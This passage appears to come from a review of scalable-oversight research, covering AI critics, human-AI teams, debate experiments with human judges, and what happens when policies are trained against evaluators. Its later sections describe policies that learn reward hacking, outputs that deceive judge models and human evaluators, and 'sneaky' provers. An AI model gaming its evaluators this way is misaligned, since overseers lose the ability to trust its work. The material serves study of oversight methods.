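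Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written them, though they had a description of the bug. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time for planted bugs and 63 per cent of the time for ChatGPT's own mistakes. The 63 per cent figure is good evidence that people found the critiques useful, but it covers only mistakes that a contractor had already noticed during ordinary work, so it can't show how CriticGPT performs on the natural mistakes that people overlook.

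McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model not trained to critique code would need about 30 times as much computing power for pre-training to miss as few planted bugs as one that was. They also found that larger critics missed fewer bugs. But ChatGPT wrote all the code, so the experiment doesn't show what happens as the model being reviewed improves.

### What the reviewers added

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did, with fewer false alarms. CriticGPT alone reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people alone did, and the teams' rate was in between.

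This is the trial's most important result for scaling. If reviewers find few bugs beyond those the critic points out, the team's false acceptance rate depends almost entirely on the critic. A more capable policy might write code with bugs that the critic no longer detects, and the reviewers would then be unlikely to find them.

The format of the trial may have exaggerated the reviewers' dependence on the critic. Giving people a form that the critic has already filled in encourages them to correct its comments rather than search for new problems. They might have found more of the bugs that the critic missed if they had been asked to record their own findings first. The programs were also short. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines, and the critic could not look through a larger project.

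### Evidence and verdicts

Critics in both trials told people what was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested how much an assistant should tell people who were judging whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. For each sentence, the assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the claim and gave a verdict, and it repeated this process 50 times. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of attempts that reached it became its confidence.

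On 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, a majority vote among people was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the assistant 60.5 per cent. Letting people decide those sentences and the assistant decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

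The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the assistant's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, average accuracy improved significantly only for people who saw just the search results and selected quotations, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict. These people were right 79.3 per cent of the time when the hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3 per cent for people working alone, and they did no worse than people working alone when it was wrong.

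Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 84–86 per cent when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. A version with arguments for both verdicts avoided this problem but did not improve accuracy. It was twice as long as any other version, so people may have ignored much of it.

When people saw evidence for the sentences left to them, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent. This figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, and some participants had already practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided individuals averaged 82.7 per cent, and evidence no longer helped on the uncertain sentences. People who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now did significantly worse than people working alone.

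The AI's verdicts did less harm in a trial on court filings, where the assistant was more reliable. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant the plaintiff a default judgment, but its staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, staff have about four minutes per debt case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed such cases with or without an assistant, producing 204 case reviews in each group.

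The assistant recommended whether to accept each of seven requirements and cited passages from the filings, which averaged about 55 pages. For example, a reviewer checking whether a debt was too old to collect needed the date of the last payment, so the assistant quoted the sentence that gave the date and linked to the page. Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 per cent less time.

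This trial also comes close to measuring how often reviewers accept flawed work as well as how often they accept sound work. Unaided students correctly rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects that should have prevented a judgment, and assisted students rejected 9. For cases where the court should have reduced the amount, the figures were 11 and 17 out of 18. Assisted students also accepted more of the cases without the first kind of defect, and about the same share of those without the second, so they weren't simply stricter.

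But these numbers are small, and some of the unaided students' false acceptances could have come from running out of time. After ten minutes, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, by one to nine points. Assisted students were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that this advantage was statistically significant. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The assistant's recommendations were wrong far less often than the verdicts on DeepMind's uncertain sentences, which were wrong four times in ten. Students could also check a correct recommendation quickly by reading the cited passage.

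### When people repeat the AI's mistakes

AI help can raise people's accuracy overall while lowering it on the cases where the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested for this with 3,957 questions from eight datasets, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. They collected answers from 416 people and took the most common answer from each group of three. Unaided groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time, close to the 65.3 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet alone.

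They tested two kinds of help. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Gemini split the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table converts their results into correct answers per 1,000 questions.

| Questions | Groups without help | Groups with help |
|---|---|---|
| 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 72 |
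| 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 545 |
| 366 that Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
| 634 that Gemini got right | 493 | 565 |

Total accuracy barely changed. It fell to 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's help and rose to 64.5 per cent with Gemini's. But groups with help corrected about 40 per cent fewer of the AI's errors. Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the lie-detection questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time. Gemini's approach often left people with nothing to work out. In one dataset about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96 per cent of the parts.

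People wrongly accepted 10.3 per cent of unsafe detailed plans without help, 18.8 per cent with Sonnet's help and 15.1 per cent with Gemini's. They were also more accurate on safe plans with help, so part of the increase may come from a greater willingness to approve any plan.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and don't establish that the help caused the differences. They defined the AI's errors using answers it gave separately, which could differ from the advice people saw. On some factual questions, the AI used a web search for the separate answers but not for the advice. The study tested each kind of help with only one model, so it can't show whether Sonnet or the list of answers caused the larger loss.

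Combining the two sources' answers afterwards was no easier. If someone could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided group, accuracy would rise to 78.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures, but even with the best selection rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. People were often right when the AI was wrong, but neither their confidence nor the AI's was a good enough guide to when this happened.

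### Teams in which the AI is better alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

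On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people alone were better than the AI alone, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team beat the people (g = 0.74) and fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

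Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for two different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | People's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 47% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 31% |

The team gained 9 points over unaided people on birds and 14 on hotel reviews. The gain was larger on the task people were worse at, but the help removed a smaller share of their errors there and left the team much less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, AI-assisted oversight would stall even as the gain over unaided people grew.

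The comparison suggests stalling but does not measure it. The tasks differ in more than people's ability, and the AI was equally accurate on both, whereas critics should improve along with the policies they review. If people with AI help are less accurate than the AI alone, that also matters less in oversight than in most uses of AI advice, because an overseer who could trust the AI's verdicts would have little need for the person.

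*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a later reanalysis of the 74 papers behind these experiments, offers a more hopeful explanation. Most of the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable. There was tentative evidence that teams did better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. The AI's explanations were associated with good team results when people received this feedback and poor results when they didn't. Because the reanalysis compared existing studies, experiments that vary the feedback directly are needed to confirm that it helps. Feedback would also be hard to provide on the outputs that most need oversight, because someone must first find out whether the evaluator's verdict was right.

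### How many points on the curve

Most of these trials compared the assistant with the unaided evaluator, which is only a rough substitute for measuring the capability gap.

| Trial | Source of the work under review | How the AI compared with unaided people | Was policy strength varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | The critic's own model, or people | Wrote less helpful critiques | No |
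| McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT, with and without planted bugs | Caught more planted bugs | No, only the critic's size |
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Gemini | 12.6 points ahead at first, 5.0 after people had practised | No |
| Worledge and colleagues | Debt buyers' court filings | 1 to 9 points ahead, depending on the requirement | There was no policy |
| Shi and colleagues | Existing sets of test questions | 2.8 points ahead for Sonnet | No |

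None of the five trials compared policies of different strength. Each gives at most one point on the unaided curve and one on the assisted curve, and the court trial offers only an analogy because its filings were not AI outputs. Points from different trials can't be joined into a curve because the tasks, people and kinds of help differ. The 106 earlier experiments cover many more capability gaps, but they can't be joined for the same reason.

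The DeepMind trials come closest to providing a second data point on the capability gap, because practice narrowed the assistant's lead over the people. Evidence helped people on the uncertain sentences when that lead was wider, but made no significant difference when it was narrower. This result is consistent with assistance either scaling or stalling, since the benefit could grow with the gap in both cases.

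The measured gaps are also small, partly by design. Shi and colleagues, for example, excluded tasks that their screening AI got right at least 70 per cent of the time, so that people would have errors to correct. In all five trials, people established the right answers by planting the flaws, checking the work more carefully or drawing on expertise. The available data points therefore lie towards the left of the graph, where people with more time or knowledge can still evaluate the work themselves.

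## Debate experiments with people judging questions beyond their knowledge

To study how people judge questions beyond their knowledge, researchers need questions that the evaluators can't answer but someone else can. Otherwise, nobody could score the results. Several experiments that use such questions test debate.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a general design for these experiments in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less about the task than the model does, try to get reliable work out of it using the oversight method being tested. Experts provide the standard for judging the result. For instance, a person with no medical training might question a model about whether two drugs are safe together, and their conclusion would be checked against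 a pharmacist's answer.

A good method brings the non-experts close to the experts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, express this as a share of the gap between them:

performance gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

If non-experts are right 50 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent with help, and experts are right 90 per cent of the time, the method closes half the gap between non-experts and experts.

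In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues needed tasks that careful people would do badly on their own but much better when they could talk to the model. They chose specialised exam questions and QuALITY, a reading test on long passages. People had only five minutes for the reading questions, which made them non-experts even though they could have found the answers with more time to read.

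*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software. Its non-experts are users who can't fully specify or check the program they want, and an expert evaluates the outcome without helping to produce it. Sandwiching can test oversight only on tasks where experts can still recognise good work.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Much of the evidence on debate with human judges comes from experiments using the QuALITY dataset. The AI debaters in the experiments from 2022 to 2024 are now outdated, but later studies use the method those experiments established.

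Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies in 2022 in which people wrote the arguments for both sides. Each side had one turn in one study and two turns in the other. Neither format helped judges with limited access to the passage answer more accurately.

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported that debate did help. Its 19 debaters and judges included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 6,300 words and punctuation marks. The judge saw only a question, two possible answers, and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater couldn't pass off an invented line as part of the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue the debate.

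Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, in which a single person argued for one answer and was assigned the wrong one half the time. Before the arguments began, judges almost always gave each answer a probability close to 50 per cent. In debates, they saw an average of 3.5 per cent of the story before reaching a verdict. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, often by holding back the passage that would have settled the question.

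Michael and colleagues also scored judges on how efficiently they reached a verdict:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50 per cent at once and stops scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by saying 50 per cent at the start. They were right three times in four, but they lost more points through extra rounds and confident mistakes than they gained from correct answers.

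In the same experiment, debate had no advantage when GPT-4 served as debater and consultant. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent).

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. The 21 human judges, who had passed a training phase and a test, were right 60 per cent of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78 per cent with consultancy and 88 per cent with debate. Readers with the full text had scored 89 per cent on hard QuALITY questions in earlier work, so debate closed nearly all of the gap between judging without the text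 and reading it. This comparison slightly favours debate, because earlier readers had all agreed on the questions in this experiment, and readers with the full text would probably have scored above 89 per cent on them.

The judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75 per cent confident in their verdicts on 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. Letting the judges question the debaters did not make them more accurate.

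The later experiments changed several things at once, so it isn't clear why debate failed in 2022 and worked afterwards. They allowed more rounds and hid the text completely from judges. The length of the debates probably mattered for Michael's judges. In a quarter of the debates they judged incorrectly, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

### A gap in information

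Hiding the text from the judge makes the debaters better informed than the judge, but no better at reasoning. If the question is why a captain in a story turned back, a debater can quote the line in which the captain finds the fuel tank empty, and the judge then understands the matter as well as anyone who has read the story. But a judge deciding whether a proof is valid may have every line of it and still not see that one step fails, and quoting that step doesn't help if the judge can't follow it.

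In one of Khan's tests, with models as judges, quotations seem to have helped the judges more than arguments did. Judges were least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote. They were much more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could do both, so the arguments mostly helped the dishonest side. This fits the finding by Kenton and colleagues that debate gave almost no benefit to model judges who had the same information as the debaters.

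Both research teams acknowledge the limitation. Khan and colleagues add that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. They expect other fields to need their own kinds of evidence, such as simulations or experimental data. But a stronger model may know things it can't easily cite, and a debate that relies on such knowledge gives the judge little to check. An honest debater may not even be able to say where an argument fails, as in the obfuscated arguments described earlier.

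The experiments therefore support the limited conclusion that two informed opponents can help an uninformed judge who can understand the evidence once somebody finds it. This is useful where the policy has read more than the evaluator, for example in a large archive. The experiments are much weaker evidence that debate helps with outputs that the evaluator could read in full and still misjudge.

### Judges who already hold a view

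Unlike readers given an unfamiliar story, evaluators often already have opinions about the work they are judging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each gave a verdict, spent three rounds with either GPT-4o debaters or a GPT-4o consultant, and then gave a second verdict. GPT-4o had reference sources to cite.

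Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges, who already trusted the scientific consensus, and 4.7 points among sceptics. Only the larger figure was statistically significant. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, but its advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

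In 140 sessions, a lone consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and about half of those judges changed their minds. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer less often when an opponent was present, in 8.6 per cent of debates compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies.

Debate raised judges' accuracy by seven percentage points, but they were still wrong on three claims in ten, and only about a fifth of their initial errors were removed. The experiment also had no group that simply read the sources, so it can't show how much of the gain required a debate.

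### Debates about little-known science

The most recent of these studies used a much stronger debater and gave it no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed judgments from 507 people about ten scientific and technical developments that the public knows little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules) and exascale computing. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant.

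In one case, people first said whether they believed supersonic aircraft exist, then chose between two more specific statements. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research into such flights but concluded they weren't viable. The debater for the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The opposing debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. After three rounds, people chose again.

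The 507 people were split across five experiments, and the main result for debate comes from 92 of them. Debate raised the number who answered correctly from 38 (41.3 per cent) to 53 (57.6 per cent), as 19 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 switching away from it. Consultancy nevertheless raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 points out of 100, a larger increase than debate produced.

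The improvement partly reflects the debate group's low starting accuracy. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges in each experiment to begin with a wrong general belief, to see whether debate corrected errors or created them. Most groups of volunteers were already split fairly evenly, and the researchers balanced the others by removing extra responses at random. They also wrote each false statement to fit the wrong general belief. In the debate group, people who held that belief chose the right statement only 20 per cent of the time, well below chance.

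Because the judges started below 50 per cent accuracy, they could improve merely by losing confidence in a false belief. If all 92 had abandoned their beliefs and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50 per cent, and that rise alone would be more than half of the measured gain. After the debates, 53 of the 92 answers were right, or about 58 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 47 to 67 per cent, so the final accuracy isn't clearly distinguishable from guessing. Judges who began with the wrong general belief ended at 44.4 per cent accuracy.

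The comparison with consultancy has a similar weakness. Debate produced a significant improvement over its starting point and consultancy did not, but the consultancy group started ten points higher. The final scores differ by nine points, and with groups of this size, a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good.

An overseer who has to approve or reject real work could do little with verdicts that are wrong four times in ten. Using only the confident verdicts doesn't solve the problem. Among the judgments of everyone who judged the same claim before and after a debate, those made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right 75 per cent of the time, and they made up just over a quarter of the total. Khan's judges kept far more of their verdicts at much higher accuracy, but they had verified quotations to rely on.

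The task was also simpler than much of the work that needs oversight. People had to choose between two statements of fact, without following a long chain of reasoning. But they were told not to look anything up, and a single search might have settled many of the questions.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carried over to a related question. For example, after reading the debate about aviation policy, some people were asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question and 58.4 per cent on the related one, which was not significantly above chance.

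### Combining several judges

Among human judges, combining individual verdicts gave the highest overall accuracy. The researchers formed 72 artificial groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's answer by their stated confidence. Accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Using the simple majority answer instead gave 62.5 per cent.

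Voting helps when individual judges are right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. If each of three judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which turns 60 per cent into about 65 per cent. It also turns 40 per cent into 35 per cent, so voting makes matters worse where most judges share a mistake. The groups in the study differed greatly in this respect. Where most members had started with the right general belief, the weighted vote was right 86.1 per cent of the time after the debate. Where most had started with the wrong one, it was right 44.4 per cent of the time. An overseer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which kind of group has voted.

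When people who had read a debate discussed it in a chat room, their accuracy did not measurably improve (it went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent), but their confidence rose.

The same debates had mixed effects on models. When no belief was suggested in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop not significant at the 5 per cent level. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. These models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did and more correct answers that a debate could overturn.

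Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debater is somewhat more capable than the judge, but not far more capable. Their results don't fit this neatly, since the human judges were presumably the furthest behind the debater and still benefited. The researchers call the interpretation tentative because they varied the judges but not the debater, and because people differ from models in more than ability.

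### Stronger debaters, same judges

To show whether debate scales, an experiment would have to keep the human judges and questions the same while the debaters improve. Two of these studies varied the debaters' skill, but none ran this test over several generations of models with a gap in reasoning ability.

Michael's experiment had weak debaters (GPT-4) and strong ones (people). With the stronger debaters, judges' accuracy rose from 78 to 84 per cent in debate and fell from 80 to 74 per cent in consultancy. Supporters of debate would predict both the rise and the fall, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through, and the participants changed over the months.

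Khan and colleagues measured the trend in more detail, though mainly with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They created 20 debaters from four models, had them debate one another, and gave each an Elo rating for persuasiveness. Each debater argued for right answers in some debates and wrong ones in others, so the researchers could also rate it separately in each role. The usual Elo formula converts the difference between these two ratings into the judge's expected accuracy when the debater faces a copy of itself.

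If a model's Elo rating for persuasiveness is 100 points higher when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one, the judge should pick the right answer 64 per cent of the time. If a better model has a 200-point advantage, the figure is 76 per cent. In debates, more persuasive models did have a larger advantage when arguing for the right answer, and judges were more accurate. With consultants the trend reversed, because selecting for persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the wrong answer.

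Khan and colleagues report that people also seemed to judge less accurately when less persuasive models debated. This is the closest evidence so far that debate scales with human judges. But all the debates were about stories the judges could not read, and the more persuasive debaters used more and longer genuine quotations. They may have helped judges mainly by finding the relevant passage, which would not help on questions where the judge already has all the evidence.

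Comparing the studies can't fill this gap. The last column shows the share of judges' initial or unaided errors that debate removed.

| Study | Debaters | What judges could rely on | Accuracy before or without debate | Accuracy with debate | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | About 50% | 84% | 68% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | About 50% | 78% | 56% |
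| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited sources | 63.2% | 70.1% | 19% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | The debaters' word | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |

Final accuracy was lowest with the most capable AI debater, but this isn't evidence that stronger debaters mislead people. The studies also differed in their questions, the judges' prior beliefs, and the evidence judges could check. The differences in evidence may explain much of the pattern. Debate removed more than half of the errors in every test where judges could trust the quotations, and less than a third where they had only citations or the debaters' own claims.

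## What happens when a policy is trained against its evaluator

Most of the people in these trials judged a policy that had never learned from their verdicts. Carro and colleagues, for example, did no training, and Khan and colleagues only selected the most persuasive of several drafts. When a policy is trained on an evaluator's verdicts, the evaluator's mistakes affect what the policy produces next. An evaluator can therefore do well on a fixed set of outputs, with or without a critic, and still fail once training begins.

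### How training removes the catchable flaws

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs and 200 of them are flawed. An evaluator with a critic catches 180 of the flawed outputs and approves everything else, so the catch rate is 90 per cent. Training then discourages the kinds of flaw the evaluator catches, but not the kinds it misses. After a while, the evaluator catches only half of the flawed outputs, even though it is as good as ever at spotting each kind of flaw.

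The catch rate can fall to 50 per cent in two very different ways. The figures are invented.

| | Before training | After, if the policy corrects its flaws | After, if the policy swaps them for flaws the evaluator misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 800 | 960 | 800 |
| Flawed outputs the evaluator catches | 180 | 20 | 100 |
| Flawed outputs the evaluator approves | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% | 50% |
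| All approved outputs | 820 | 980 | 900 |
| Flawed share of approved outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 11.1% |

If the policy corrects its flaws, the evaluator still misses the same 20 flawed outputs, which are now half of those that remain. If the policy swaps its flaws for ones the evaluator misses, its work is no better than before, but the evaluator approves five times as many flawed outputs.

Approval rises in both cases, and a static test would detect neither change. If an experimenter gave the evaluator the original 200 flawed outputs again, it would still catch 90 per cent of them. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter needs ground truth for the new outputs.

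The policy's answers can also become less correct, because real evaluators reject some sound work. A wrong answer that always wins approval earns more reward than a right answer that wins it nine times in ten. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a model learning from a judge's verdicts on debates can end up with a large error even if the judge makes only a few mistakes.

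### Rising approval and falling quality

Researchers call this problem reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The standard account is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). They treated the scores of a "gold-standard" model as the truth and trained policies against other models that had been trained to imitate those scores. As policy training went on, the scores given by the imitating models kept rising, while the gold-standard score first rose and then fell.

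In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to check whether a static test predicts what happens in training. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained a judge with 14 billion parameters to score outputs directly and one with 4 billion to reason first. On a fixed set of outputs, the two agreed with the gold standard almost equally well, scoring 87.8 and 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement.

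The direct judge had done slightly better on the static test, but the policy trained against it earned higher and higher scores from that judge and lower ones from the gold standard. The policy trained against the reasoning judge earned high scores from both.

But Liu and colleagues found that this second policy had learned to write outputs that deceived the gold standard too. The same outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons there and ranked above far more capable models. Researchers who rely on a stronger model for ground truth could mistake this for success.

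Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check their answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics against several judges, in 12 pairings. The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 78 to 99 per cent while accuracy fell from 61 to 43 per cent. Rewarding the same policy for right answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so the judge was the problem. One of the better judges accepted a neatly written solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

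Wang also asked whether the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the policy. Better judges ended up accepting a smaller share of wrong answers. In one planned comparison, a judge with a large lead over its policy failed 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations. The judge was at least as large as the policy in all but one pairing, so the results provide little evidence about a policy much more capable than its judge.

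### When the evaluators are people

People might notice mistakes that these judges missed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested this by having people evaluate a policy's outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. In the reading task, 35 people with access to a long passage had three minutes to check an answer about it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

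Having people judge every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes for human approval. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the students' own tests were mostly simple.

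| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the policies' work after training, although its correctness barely changed. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. People also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes for reading in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

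This is the best evidence that optimisation pressure can weaken human oversight even when the capability gap stays the same. The policies got no better at the tasks, yet false acceptance rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. The evaluators also had no AI help. An AI critic might have caught the errors they missed, or the policy might have learned to make errors that got past the critic too.

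### Training for work that people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. It got many more right, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training.

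Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model, the verifier, and trained the two in alternating rounds. The verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the large model then trained in two roles. It was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, which had to be right in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The researchers added solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data for the next round. The verifier could therefore keep learning from flaws it had recently missed, which the evaluator in the invented example never did.

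The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. By the end, far more of the helpful solutions were right than before training, and contractors could check them just as easily. But the model still got fewer answers right than the one trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax". Contractors also seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot with design flaws.

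Kirchner and colleagues ran one of the few training experiments that varied the capability gap. Training went similarly when the verifier's pre-training compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak model whose solutions were hard to check. Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the model, because the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings, but they suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work.

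Separate models were also trained just to fool the verifier. When the verifier had a hundredth of the large model's computing power, none of these attacks succeeded after the first round. When it had a thousandth, some attacks kept succeeding until the fourth. Within the range where the method worked, the verifier therefore needed more rounds to resist attacks when the gap was wider.

The method needs known correct answers to train both models. For work beyond human knowledge, nobody could tell the verifier which convincing solutions were wrong. The contractors also had no critic, so any benefit they got from the verifier came through solutions that were easier to follow.

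### Training with an opponent

Debate offers a way to train without known answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about the QuALITY stories against copies of themselves. The judge, also a model, became about 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment could show whether better debaters help the judge, but not whether a policy that chooses its own answers becomes more truthful.

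*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, trains one model as both solver and critic, with a weaker model that never changes as the judge. The solver answers a competition mathematics problem, the critic argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge votes eight times on whether the answer is right. If the solver wins a share r of the votes, its reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. The researchers use the true answers only to measure the results.

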